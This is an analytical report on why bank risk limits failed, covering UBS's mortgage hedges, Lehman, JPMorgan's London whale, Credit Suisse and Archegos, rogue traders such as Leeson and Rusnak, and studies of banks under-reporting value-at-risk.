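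In a simplified example, a desk buys protection on $2 billion of lower-rated mortgage tranches at 2% a year, which costs $40 million, and covers that cost by selling protection on $16 billion of super-senior tranches at 0.25%. If the mortgage market weakens slightly, the lower-rated tranches fall much more than the super-senior ones and the desk makes money. Under a limit on sensitivity to small changes, the trade would therefore count as a bet against mortgages. But the desk can gain at most $2 billion on the protection it bought, and a 12.5% fall in the super-senior tranches cancels that gain. If they fall by half, the desk loses $6 billion overall. A cap on the amount of protection sold would have restricted the trade even if everyone had misjudged how the two kinds of tranche would move.

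### What the better performers did

The supervisors sent a questionnaire to the 11 firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. Some firms had identified the danger by mid-2006, when they could still sell or hedge at a reasonable price. By the second quarter of 2007, it was becoming too late to hedge cheaply. A few of the firms that reacted early had seen defaults rising in their own consumer lending businesses and used that information to reduce their CDO holdings.

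These firms were also more sceptical of ratings and had staff who could value the underlying mortgages. Once the turmoil began, some made their traders sell part of a position to find out what the whole position was worth. If a $100 million piece of a $10 billion position sells for $92 million, the remaining $9.9 billion is probably worth no more than about $9.1 billion. The price may be unusually low if few buyers are active, but it is better evidence than an untested valuation.

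The firms that performed better compared several measures with different assumptions, sometimes including the gross size of positions. They also charged their business lines for using the balance sheet and promising liquidity. The less successful firms tended to rely on one or a few measures and rarely questioned the results. Several told the supervisors that their systems assigned no net risk to bonds with matching credit protection, because the prices of the two had moved together in the past.

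The model's main flaw was that it treated a CDO tranche like a corporate bond, so more recent data alone would not have solved the problem. Most firms' VaR rose by 30% to 80% when they used market data from the turmoil. An 80% increase would take the example's VaR before hedging from $9.3 million to about $17 million, or about 1% of a $1.8 billion loss.

The comparison is weak because it covers few firms and the supervisors already knew which of them had lost money when they judged their practices. A bank that avoided mortgages by luck could easily have seemed well managed. The Group also warned that the turmoil was not over. Its evidence on why measures failed is more convincing than its ranking of management styles, because a model that assigns zero risk to a $10 billion position is defective whether or not the position loses money.

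### Limits that rely less on models

Several of the firms told the supervisors that notional limits, which cap a position's face value, were useful because they contain no assumptions about correlation or liquidity. If the desk in the example could own only $2 billion of super-senior tranches, a 20% fall in their value would cost it $360 million after the hedge.

A desk with only a notional limit has a reason to buy the riskiest assets it can, because they usually earn the most per dollar of face value. Adding a VaR limit makes this harder. The bank still has to decide which products share a limit, and new products are the most likely to fall under none of the existing ones. The bank could set the limit for new products at zero until the risk function has reviewed them, though this would delay some harmless business.

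A gross limit counts positions without deducting their hedges. UBS's exposure to US mortgages was CHF 240 billion gross and CHF 108 billion net. If a gross limit counts the hedge as well as the position, a trader who hedges $1 billion of bonds uses twice as much of the limit as one who doesn't. A bank can avoid penalising hedges by capping only what it owns and the protection it has sold. It can also deduct no more than a hedge could actually pay. In the earlier example, the net exposure would then be $9.8 billion instead of zero. This rule would have taken little effort to apply, and it would have revealed the exposure in the AMPS trades. Monoline insurers promised to pay much more, so UBS would also have needed to limit how much protection it bought from each one.

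Some banks now keep a list of risks that their VaR models cannot measure well and hold capital against them. *RNIV charges account for big chunk of Swiss banks' capital* reports that in one quarter these risks accounted for $329 million of UBS's $878 million market-risk requirement. A bank could divide such an amount among its desks as limits. But a bank can list only the risks it has noticed, and a manager who believed in 2006 that the AMPS hedges were complete would not have listed the risk they left uncovered.

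A cap on the face value of all positions that rely on proxy prices would apply even if nobody suspected the proxies were misleading. But it would also restrict new products that are safe, and it would stop applying once a product had a few calm years of its own prices, which might be as misleading as the proxy.

Charging desks for funding can limit a dangerous position even if nobody recognises the danger. Until the summer of 2007, all of UBS's businesses borrowed from the bank on the same favourable terms, whatever they bought. Super-senior tranches paid little more than the desk's cost of borrowing, so the desk needed a huge amount of them to make a worthwhile profit. If the margin is 0.15%, a $10 billion position earns $15 million a year, and an extra funding charge of 0.2% would turn this into a loss of $5 million. But the same charge would cost the average Treasury desk, with $26.7 billion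 of positions, about $53 million a year, so a bank would have to set a lower rate for assets it can easily sell.

### Did managers want the exposure?

Perhaps the measures failed because managers did not want better ones. UBS's board had ambitious profit targets and wanted to catch up with competitors. The bank bought $20.8 billion of super-senior tranches from other firms, and difficulty selling its own tranches cannot explain those purchases. Its risk managers had rejected harsher stress assumptions as unrealistic. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes the CDO and mortgage teams asking for higher limits in 2007 while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms recognised the additional risks and accepted them.

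The Swiss Federal Banking Commission nevertheless found no evidence that UBS's managers knowingly took incalculable risks to earn bonuses, or that risk staff recognised the danger and ignored it. The analysts had not expected AAA-rated securities to suffer either. This finding deserves some caution, because the Commission relied partly on UBS's own inquiry, and a bank would rather admit to poor measurement than to recklessness. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* notes that the bank's legal and audit departments prepared the inquiry with help from outside law firms.

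UBS's response to the risks it could see is better evidence. Its senior managers and directors repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits and turned down several loans to heavily indebted companies, which they would have had little reason to do if they had simply wanted as much risk as possible. They would probably have acted on a report showing $50 billion of tranches hedged against only the first few per cent of losses, at least if it had arrived in 2006.

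But the managers who rejected hard balance-sheet limits in March 2007 could see without a better VaR model that the balance sheet was growing quickly. They trusted their existing risk measures, which supported a profitable business. The FCIC wrote that senior executives at Citigroup, Merrill and UBS "apparently did not accept or perhaps even understand the risks", which leaves both possibilities open. Better measurement would probably have reduced UBS's losses considerably, but it would have helped much less at a firm like Lehman Brothers, whose managers knew they were exceeding their limits.

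## Why did known breaches not stop the losses at Lehman, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse?

Unlike UBS's mortgage securities, the positions that hurt Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse exceeded limits while there was still time to reduce them. Lehman went over its main firm-wide limit more than a year before it failed. JPMorgan's traders broke their limits within weeks of starting to enlarge a losing portfolio, and one of Credit Suisse's clients was over its limits for most of a year. At all three banks, managers with the power to act knew about the breaches.

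### Lehman's risk appetite limit

Lehman Brothers' *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a set of slides for the American securities regulator, defines risk appetite as the revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year, at 95% confidence. If Lehman fully used a limit of $2.3 billion, it would expect to lose more than that in only one year in 20.

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), an investigation of Lehman's failure for the bankruptcy court, found that Lehman considered its firm-wide risk limit its hardest. If the firm exceeded it, a committee of its most senior executives had to decide what to do. One witness thought the committee could only order a cut in risk, but most staff believed it could also grant a reprieve or raise the limit. So the executives could change the limit that was supposed to contain their own strategy.

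That strategy became much riskier in 2006. Lehman had mostly bought mortgages and loans to sell them on, but its managers decided to keep more assets, particularly commercial property, private equity and loans to heavily indebted companies. Under a plan presented in March, risk appetite would have grown by 15% a year, taking the limit from $2.3 billion to about $2.6 billion. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion in fiscal 2007. After an apparent compromise with other senior managers, the limit became $3.3 billion, up 43% from $2.3 billion. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and the old method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

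Lehman used up the new limit within a few months. In May 2007 it committed to buying part of Archstone, a large property company. This included $2.3 billion of bridge equity, an ownership stake that it hoped to resell quickly. It left the stake out of its risk calculation until August. In July, staff told the securities regulator that VaR was more of a "speed bump", while risk appetite was the true hard limit. Valukas concluded that the breach would have been obvious at once if Lehman had counted Archstone promptly. After Lehman counted it, the firm stayed over the limit for several more months, and managers then raised the limit again. By December 2007, three increases in a year had brought it to $4.0 billion.

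Lehman also limited the size of any single leveraged loan (a loan to a heavily indebted company) and how much it could lose on one. It had agreed with credit rating agencies to adopt such limits, and told outsiders that it would waive them only in "rare circumstances". Lehman had to turn down or shrink its part in several large deals because the limits depended partly on its equity, which was smaller than its competitors'. In late 2006 its managers stopped enforcing them. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, the head of the credit business, objected, but three more senior executives overruled them. Lehman never applied these limits to commercial property, although some risk managers wanted it to. It eventually exceeded its separate concentration limits by 70% for commercial property and 100% for leveraged loans.

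Stress tests could have warned managers about these assets, but Lehman had designed its tests for securities that it traded. They left out commercial property and private equity, and until late 2007 they also left out loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made. Lehman seems to have left out the loans by accident. Excluding property and private equity made some sense in 2005, when Lehman owned little of either. In 2008, risk staff ran two experimental tests that included both. One projected a loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from positions that the regular tests had left out. The other projected a loss of $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from such positions. Nobody showed these results to senior managers.

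Lehman's directors knew about the strategy and supported it. Managers told them that the firm was taking more risk and had exceeded its firm-wide limit, but did not disclose the full size or duration of the breaches. Most directors later said they would have liked to know more if the breaches were significant and lasting, but would not necessarily have acted. The managers believed the trouble in subprime mortgages would not spread. They also remembered earlier downturns in which Lehman had gained business by expanding while its competitors retreated.

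Valukas found no grounds for legal claims against the officers or directors over risk management. The limits were internal rules with no legal force, and the law of Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated, protects business decisions unless they are grossly negligent. But he also found that managers had regularly disregarded or overruled the firm's risk controls.

A stricter limit would probably have left Lehman with fewer assets it could not sell. Its net assets grew by $128 billion between late 2006 and early 2008, and by one measure less liquid assets accounted for more than two-thirds of this growth. It is harder to know whether the firm would have survived. Some of the growth was involuntary, because investors stopped buying the mortgages Lehman had meant to sell. The firm failed because lenders lost confidence and it ran out of cash.

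### JPMorgan's new VaR model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives with a net face value of $51 billion at the end of 2011. The portfolio included a lot of protection against company defaults, and this protection lost value when credit markets rallied in January 2012. To offset the losses, the traders sold protection on other credit indices. These positions brought in premiums and would gain value if the rally continued, but they also made the portfolio larger.

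According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the CIO broke its $95 million VaR limit in January and pushed the whole bank above its own $125 million limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until 31 January. Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, approved a temporary increase in the CIO's limit to $105 million.

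Emails had told the managers that a new VaR model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, and they were waiting for it while the traders kept adding to the portfolio. On 27 January, a risk officer in London reported that the CIO had broken even its temporary limit. Each additional $1 billion of one index was adding about $1 million of VaR. He expected the bank to approve the new model the following Monday, and wrote that "limit issues should therefore cease".

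The table compares the CIO's VaR for 27 January under both models with the permanent limit, half the permanent limit, and a recommended lower limit that the bank did not adopt.

| Model | VaR | Utilisation at $95m | Utilisation at $70m | Utilisation at $47.5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $132m | 139% | 189% | 278% |
| New | $66m | 69% | 94% | 139% |

If a new model halves the VaR of the same positions, the bank has to halve the limit to keep its control as tight as before. Half of the CIO's $95 million limit was $47.5 million, and the CIO would still have been 39% over that. The recommended $70 million limit would have ended the breach, as the $95 million limit did, but it would have left the traders little room to add to their positions. If an extra $1 billion of the index added $0.5 million to VaR under the new model, the traders could have added about $8 billion under a $70 million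 limit and about $58 billion under the $95 million limit.

JPMorgan left the limit alone although it had barely tested the new model. A bank willing to risk $95 million a day can reasonably allow larger positions if its old model overstated the risk, but that depends on the new model being right. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. This time its model reviewers did little backtesting, because the CIO lacked the data. They found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody ever completed the plans. The model's developer told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he was very surprised to learn it had halved the CIO's VaR.

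By the end of March, the portfolio's net face value had tripled to $157 billion. On 6 April the CIO's VaR was $68 million under the new model but would have been $192 million under the old one, well above the limit for the entire bank. Later that month, a risk officer found that the CIO was about to push the bank over its limit again, although the CIO was well within its own limit. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

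As well as breaching its VaR limit, the CIO repeatedly broke two limits on losses from wider credit spreads, breached its stress loss limit and passed its stop-loss thresholds. A new VaR model was no reason to dismiss these other breaches. The CIO also had no concentration limits.

JPMorgan told the Subcommittee that letting traders take more risk was not its reason for changing the model. The CIO's new chief risk officer was reviewing all its limits, and the VaR limit was due for reconsideration in March. That month, the responsible committee looked at a proposal and planned several more weeks of discussion. Drew said that "everything can't happen at once". The staff were plausibly busy, but they had found time to hurry the new model through. Dimon told Congress that the model had allowed the traders to take more risk and had contributed to the loss. The OCC, the bank's supervisor, had received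 copies of internal emails about the model change but asked no questions at the time.

The Subcommittee probably overstated the new model's role when it concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without it. Managers had already raised the VaR limit once and had let the traders continue despite breaches of other limits, so they might well have raised the VaR limit again. But they would then have had to approve a VaR of $192 million for one office, which is much harder to do without asking what the traders were doing.

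### Archegos at Credit Suisse

The limits that failed at Credit Suisse applied to a client, Archegos, which managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Archegos bet on shares mainly through swaps. When a share rose, Credit Suisse paid Archegos the gain, and when it fell, Archegos paid Credit Suisse the loss. The bank meant to hedge these bets, so its main risk was that Archegos would be unable to pay after a sharp fall. It required a deposit, called margin, to cover this risk.

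According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for the bank's board, the margin on these swaps averaged about 20% until 2019. At that level, the swaps' potential exposure (an estimate, at 95% confidence, of how much the bank could lose if a client defaulted) had never exceeded the bank's limit. Archegos then asked for a lower rate, pointing out that another bank required less, and Credit Suisse reduced it to 7.5%. This margin was a fixed dollar amount for the life of each swap. If Archegos deposited $7.5 million for a $100 million position and the shares rose by half, the deposit would cover only 5% of the resulting $150 million position.

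When Credit Suisse agreed to the lower rate, Archegos's swaps were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it held in another account at the bank. In 2020 the swaps became bets on rising prices as well. The bank had a limit on potential exposure and another on stress loss, the amount it would lose in a market crash after using up the margin.

| Date in 2020 | Measure | Exposure | Limit | Utilisation |
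|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Potential exposure | $203m | $20m | 1,015% |
| 15 July | Stress loss | $604m | $250m | 242% |
| 22 July | Stress loss | $828m | $250m | 331% |
| 24 August | Potential exposure | $528m | $20m | 2,640% |
| 1 September | Stress loss, milder scenario | Almost $500m | $250m | Almost 200% |

Staff had some reason to distrust the figures for potential exposure. The bank had changed its model in January 2020, and the new one produced several large errors. Investigating a suspicious figure took a long time, and many people ignored the breaches. But the stress losses came from a different calculation and pointed to the same danger.

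The business then asked the risk function to replace the stress scenario, which assumed a 30% fall in developed markets, with one that assumed a 20% fall. This reduces the calculated exposure by more than a third, because the bank subtracts the client's margin from the loss. If a client has bet $5 billion on rising shares and deposited $700 million, a 30% fall would leave the bank with a loss of $800 million, and a 20% fall with a loss of $300 million. The business argued that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. Risk managers agreed to the change, but Archegos was still over the limit.

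In early 2021, Credit Suisse's risk function lowered Archegos's credit rating and raised its limits at the same time. The limit on stress losses went from $250 million to $500 million, and the limit on potential exposure from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance for a client with the new rating was $10 million.

Credit Suisse's business and credit risk staff discussed Archegos's breaches for months, and one credit analyst complained that the team managing the client's risk had lost its experienced people. A salesman who used to cover Archegos now ran that team. In September 2020 a new committee that included the investment bank's chief risk officer and its head of equities discussed Archegos, but it set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not return to the subject for almost six months. The chief executive of the investment bank and the chief risk officer of the whole group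 recalled first hearing of Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the default. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* notes that American rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly exposure reports, and that the lawyers' account leaves out who did so.

Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin on three days' notice, but its managers feared that Archegos would take its business elsewhere. In February 2021, engineers calculated that applying the rules for Archegos's other account to its swaps would require an extra $3 billion in margin. The head of the risk team had an analyst prepare a proposal for about $1.3 billion instead, which Archegos ignored. On 8 March the committee decided to move Archegos to the new system within a couple of weeks, or ask for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Between 11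 and 19 March, the bank instead returned $2.4 billion to Archegos. The bank could not simply keep this money because it exceeded the required margin, but much of it would not have been surplus if the bank had raised the requirement first.

Archegos defaulted on 26 March after several of its largest shareholdings fell sharply, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The investigators thought that Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the size of its positions elsewhere, but that the bank still knew enough to act. If the bank had held another $3 billion of margin against the same positions, it would have lost about $2.5 billion. Archegos might also have refused to pay the extra margin and left. The business feared this, but it would have been the best outcome for the bank.

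Credit Suisse (2021) accepted the investigation's findings. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay.

### Four ways to deal with a breach

Apart from reducing the risk, managers at the three banks found four ways to deal with a breach.

| Response | Lehman | JPMorgan | Credit Suisse |
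|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | From $2.3bn to $4.0bn in a year | From $95m to $105m for the CIO, and $125m to $140m for the bank | Doubled for stress losses, raised by 150% for potential exposure |
| Change the measure | Left out Archstone for about three months | New model halved VaR | Milder stress scenario |
| Explain the breach away | A downturn was a chance to expand | The old model overstated risk | The exposure model was unreliable and the shares were easy to sell |
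| Miss or omit a deadline | Stayed over the limit for months | Review of limits ran past March | No deadline in September 2020, and a late one in March 2021 |

Some of the explanations were partly true. Credit Suisse's model did have errors, and Lehman had done well in earlier downturns. Raising a limit can also be the right decision. But managers relied on each explanation without asking what would happen if it was wrong. JPMorgan could have kept the portfolio at its January size while it compared the old VaR model, which might have overstated the risk, with the new one. Credit Suisse could have refused new swaps until it had checked the exposure figures.

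Complying with the limits would also have hurt each bank immediately and visibly. Lehman would have given up deals, JPMorgan's traders would probably have had to accept losses, and Credit Suisse might have lost a client. The harm from tolerating the breach might never have come. A manager who weighs the two will often find a reason to wait, even if nobody is dishonest. The investigators at Credit Suisse found no fraud or ill intent among the staff.

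A bank needs different safeguards for these responses. Expiry dates and approval from outside the business help when the response is a temporary increase. JPMorgan had both, but by the time its increase expired on schedule, the new model had made it unnecessary. The CIO would have stayed in breach if every model change had required a new limit that allowed no larger positions than before until somebody approved them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate both breaches of limits and models that substantially lower measured risk.

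For Credit Suisse, the most useful safeguard would have been a deadline with an automatic consequence, such as a ban on new positions after ten days over the limit. The bank's escalation rules already required the investment bank's chief risk officer to sign off on stress-loss breaches above $125 million, but they did not require him to end the breaches. After the loss, the bank introduced strict time limits for doing so.

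None of this would have been enough at Lehman, where the most senior executives wanted more risk and the directors agreed with them. If the board had known that the limit had risen by 74% in a year and that the firm was still over it, the directors might have reconsidered, but their later statements suggest they might also have approved.

### Banks that escaped and breaches that did no harm

Goldman Sachs cut its mortgage exposure in 2006 and 2007, while Lehman was raising its limits. In January 2008, Lehman's managers told their board that most competitors, though not Goldman Sachs or JPMorgan, had suffered large losses. The managers saw those losses as a reason to expand while competitors were weak.

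This contrast shows that a large bank could get out in time, but it is weak evidence that Goldman had better limits. A bank can cut a position because its traders dislike the market, because its finance staff notice daily losses or because a limit forces it to. A firm that manages risk well at one time also may not keep doing so. JPMorgan is on the list, but four years later it let a trading portfolio triple in size after a breach.

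Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos allow a narrower comparison, because the bank, client and type of limit were the same. When margin was about 20%, the swaps did not breach the limit on potential exposure. Positions were also smaller and markets calmer then, so margin does not fully explain the later breach. But the bank could reduce the breach when it insisted on more margin. In early March 2021, after it secured an additional $500 million, the exposure briefly fell back below the limit, which the bank had by then raised.

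Investigators usually study breaches that ended in disaster, which makes breaches look more dangerous than they are. In October 2020, Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 180 active and 824 passive breaches of exposure limits that were still open. The active ones had been open for an average of 47 days and the passive ones for 100. If 1% of these 1,004 breaches had each led to a loss the size of the one on Archegos, the bank would have lost about $55 billion. Most of them must have ended harmlessly, and if a risk manager had demanded an emergency meeting about each one, her colleagues would soon have stopped listening to her.

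Hindsight adds to this effect. An email asking why VaR is so high looks routine unless the bank later loses billions, in which case it looks like an ignored alarm. To find out how well breaches predict losses, a supervisor would have to follow every large breach at several banks, including those that managers tolerated without any loss. The supervisor could sensibly start by comparing breaches by size and duration. Even among a thousand open breaches, few clients are likely to have been at 26 times their limit, as Archegos was that August.

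## Do traders and banks understate risk near their limits?

Credit Suisse's auditors could count 1,004 open breaches because the breaches appeared in the bank's own figures. A trader near her limit can avoid a recorded breach by reporting less risk than she has taken. She can hide a position, often by inventing a trade that seems to cancel it, or misstate what the position is worth. The choice of model can also lower the reported figure, though the bank usually makes that choice rather than the trader. JPMorgan's new VaR model had this effect, whatever its purpose.

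Suppose a trader's VaR limit is $10 million and her bonds have a VaR of $14 million. If she enters a false sale of half the bonds, the bank calculates a VaR of $7 million. If she instead values them each day at the average of that day's price and the previous day's, and the true daily changes are independent, the standard deviation of the recorded changes is 29% lower and the VaR based on them is $9.9 million. A model that assumes 30% less volatility gives a VaR of $9.8 million. False values also hide losses, so they can keep a desk within a stop-loss limit too.

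### Traders who hid their positions

The London bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of trading by Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the official British inquiry. Barings allowed Leeson to trade only on price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, buying on one and selling on the other, so his limit on unmatched positions was in effect zero. He hid losing bets on Japanese shares and bonds in secret accounts. Because he also ran the office that recorded his trades, he could falsify the records. The bets cost Barings £927 million.

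Barings had several reasons to look more closely. At one point, trading that should have been almost riskless produced more than 60% of its worldwide derivatives revenue. The trading also needed more and more cash, and Barings set no limit on this funding, which reached twice the group's capital. According to The Independent, the Singapore exchange complained on 11 January that Barings could not explain a $100 million margin shortfall in one of the accounts. In February the head of group risk control dismissed a $75 million discrepancy as an "operational error". The hidden losses were a little over £200 million at the end of 1994, against capital of about £350 million, so Barings might have survived if it had investigated the exchange's complaint at once.

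John Rusnak, a currency trader at Allfirst, the American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks (AIB), had a VaR limit of $1.55 million. The Irish Echo's *AIB execs debate findings of probe* (2011) puts the fraud at $691 million. If the limit applied to one-day losses and he had used all of it every day for five years, his total profit or loss would have had a standard deviation of only about $24 million. His real positions must have been far larger than the bank's figures showed.

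Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) explains how Rusnak hid his losses. He had bought yen, which then fell, and he covered the loss with pairs of invented options. In a simplified example, he records that he has sold an option to a bank in Tokyo for $20 million and bought a matching one from the same bank for the same price, so no money changes hands. The option he "sold" expires that evening, but the one he "bought" lasts another month. The next morning, Allfirst's books show only the option he "bought", as an asset worth $20 million. This offsets the loss on the yen and also looks like a hedge, which lowers VaR. Before the month ends, he replaces it with another invented option.

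Allfirst did not produce a list of options that expired on the day they began. Its policy was to confirm every trade with the other bank, but the employee responsible for confirmations did not confirm these pairs, perhaps because that would have meant phoning Asia in the middle of the night.

Rusnak also lowered his VaR more directly, by reporting false trades. The employee who calculated his VaR used a spreadsheet that took some figures from Rusnak's computer, including trades he claimed to have made late in the day. AIB's finance staff later found such trades on 52 of the 58 days they sampled. Sometimes he left the same one in place for three days. Nobody checked whether these trades appeared in the next day's records, so he rarely seemed to exceed his limit. The investigators called their report preliminary because they had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them, but the evidence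 for the false trades came from Allfirst's own records.

Rusnak visibly exceeded another limit, on how much Allfirst could have at stake with UBS. The Irish Times' *Poor checks and balances allowed the fraud to happen* quotes the investigators' finding that he exceeded this $100 million limit by $86 million. Staff put this down to "trader error", and two offices each thought the other should investigate. In March 2000, Citibank asked AIB whether Allfirst could cover a settlement of more than $1 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Ludwig report fails to tackle issue of Bank of America claim*. AIB responded by asking Allfirst's risk staff for a "discreet" inquiry. Rusnak's small VaR limit may even have helped him avoid scrutiny. The Irish Times' *Cronin was 'key weak link' in control process* lists it among the reasons senior managers paid his business little attention.

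At National Australia Bank (NAB), by contrast, the VaR limit did detect a problem. Four currency options traders consistently breached their limits over two years. According to *NAB publishes report on options losses*, which covers an inquiry by the accounting firm PwC, managers approved the breaches and risk staff did not escalate them to the chief executive. The traders also misstated the value of their portfolio. By 12 January 2004 they had entered false transactions reportedly worth A$185 million, according to Finance Train's *Case Study*. The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes* reports that they went undetected for up to three months, until junior staff alerted management. The bank lost A$360 million.

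NAB's managers had some reason to distrust the VaR figures. The Australian regulator, APRA, later withdrew permission for the bank's model, partly because its VaR for currency options was inaccurate (*NAB releases Apra report*). But an inaccurate model was a reason to check the positions, and the managers approved them instead. APRA had also raised concerns about risk management with NAB's board in January 2003 (Financial Standard, *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003*, 2004). One director, Walter (2004), told the board that it could not present PwC's inquiry as independent. PwC replied that APRA's separate inquiry had confirmed its findings (East & Partners, *PwC boss lays down the law to Walters*, 2004).

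Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 on Jérôme Kerviel's bets on share indices, and UBS lost about $2.2 billion in 2011 on Kweku Adoboli's trades. Both traders entered fake trades that seemed to hedge their real ones, so limits on net exposure did not stop them. The derivatives exchange Eurex had questioned Kerviel's trading in November 2007, and Société Générale accepted his explanation. At UBS, nobody investigated why the desk's profits had risen by more than its end-of-day positions could explain.

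### What a bank gains from a low VaR

Banks face a similar temptation because their capital requirements may depend on the VaR they report. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes a trade-off between a lower requirement now and a penalty later. Under the Basel rules that applied for many years, the requirement was roughly the bank's ten-day VaR multiplied by a number *k*. This multiplier was 3 for a bank with four or fewer backtesting exceptions in a year, and it rose with each further exception to a maximum of 4 at ten.

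Let *V* be the bank's true VaR, and suppose it reports (1 − *s*)*V*. It immediately saves 3*sV* of capital. After the exceptions accumulate, it must hold *k*(1 − *s*)*V*, while an honest bank holds 3*V*. The table shows the effect for a bank with a true VaR of $300 million and normally distributed results.

| | Correct VaR | VaR 20% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ten-day VaR | $300m | $240m |
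| Capital at first | $900m | $720m |
| Exceptions expected in a year | 2.5 | About 8 |
| *k* for the expected number of exceptions | 3 | 3.75 |
| Capital after a year | $900m | $900m |

The penalty only raises the dishonest bank's capital requirement to the honest bank's level, and it comes late. At two exceptions a quarter, the bank benefits from the lower requirement for more than six months before its fifth exception. By then it may have earned enough profit to meet the higher requirement, or markets may have recovered and made new capital cheaper to raise. If markets are calm, the bank could avoid the penalty entirely.

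Since *k* cannot exceed 4, a bank that understates its VaR by 25% or more never has to hold more capital than an honest one under this formula. Its main worry should be the supervisor, who after five exceptions can demand proof that the model is sound and after ten may withdraw permission to use it.

### Exceptions as a test of honesty

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined whether banks understate their risk when they are short of capital. They counted exceptions, the days when a bank loses more than its reported VaR, because their frequency should not depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that doubles its positions should report twice the VaR and still lose more than that on only one day in 100. If exceptions become more common when equity is low, the bank may be reporting too little risk.

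The main sample has 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A correct model would produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. When a bank's equity at the start of a quarter was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. The estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in the same quarter.

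If an honest bank has 0.63 exceptions and the weaker bank has 1.80, the weaker bank's VaR is about 18% too low, assuming normally distributed results. This is close to the economists' rough estimate of 20%. In 2008 the average VaR-based requirement in their sample was $1.67 billion, and a fifth of that is about $330 million. However, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity is large. It would take a typical bank in the sample from about 5.6% of assets to 3.4%, so an ordinary bad quarter should have a much smaller effect.

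The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger when under-reporting would have been more valuable. It was more than twice as strong at banks with large trading businesses, and almost twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by at least 5%, which makes new equity harder to raise. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman failed, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions. Reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility at banks with low equity. This suggests that these banks used their freedom to choose volatility estimates, although the result was only weakly significant.

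Another test used the jump in penalties at the fifth exception. A bank with few exceptions has a strong reason to stay below five, but a bank that already expects to reach five has less to lose from reporting a low VaR. Banks with no more than three exceptions over the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, while banks with four to eight averaged 2.38. The economists argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly at this point, and they found no meaningful results when they repeated the test at other points. But the higher group has only 24 observations. Exceptions also cluster in turbulent periods, so a bank whose model adjusts slowly could easily have four in one half-year and several more in the next.

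Most of the evidence comes from the financial crisis. Without the crisis quarters, and with the same controls, the effect of equity was indistinguishable from zero. A bank with large mortgage holdings might have both lost equity and modeled those holdings poorly, without meaning to mislead anyone. The main result held when the economists excluded 2007 and when they controlled for earlier exceptions, so honest mistakes probably do not explain all of it. But it is impossible to tell from exceptions whether a manager deliberately picked a low volatility estimate or put off updating a model because the new figure would be inconvenient.

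More recently, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks simulate losses, how much price history they use and what holding period they assume. Each choice was associated with differences in reported risk, and banks with low equity tended to choose less conservative methods. Suppose one calm year of data gives a VaR of $10 million, while three years that include a crisis give $20 million. A bank can defend the short history as more relevant or the long one as more complete, so a supervisor would struggle to prove bad faith either way. In a separate paper, Sizova used a larger sample than Begley and colleagues and also found evidence of under-reporting.

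Studies of loans have found similar patterns. Begley and colleagues note that Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) found that banks' internal models systematically underestimated the credit risk of their loans. Plosser and Santos (2014) compared different banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, and found that banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. In one way this is better evidence than a count of exceptions, because the banks are judging the same borrower at the same time.

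These studies concern a bank's capital, not a desk's limit. A desk head who has used 95% of her VaR limit has a similar reason to want a lower figure, but she usually has less control over the model. The FR VV-1 reports on individual desks would allow a direct test. If desks had more exceptions after approaching their limits than at other times, while other desks in the same market had no such increase, that would be good evidence of under-reporting.

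### Banks that reported too much risk

Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found that VaRs at large Canadian banks were too high, so they overstated risk. Berkowitz and O'Brien had found the same at six American banks. Some of the banks that Begley and colleagues studied also seem to have overstated risk. Bank of New York Mellon had about three exceptions in 12 years and Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce about six, when a correct model would have produced about 30 for each.

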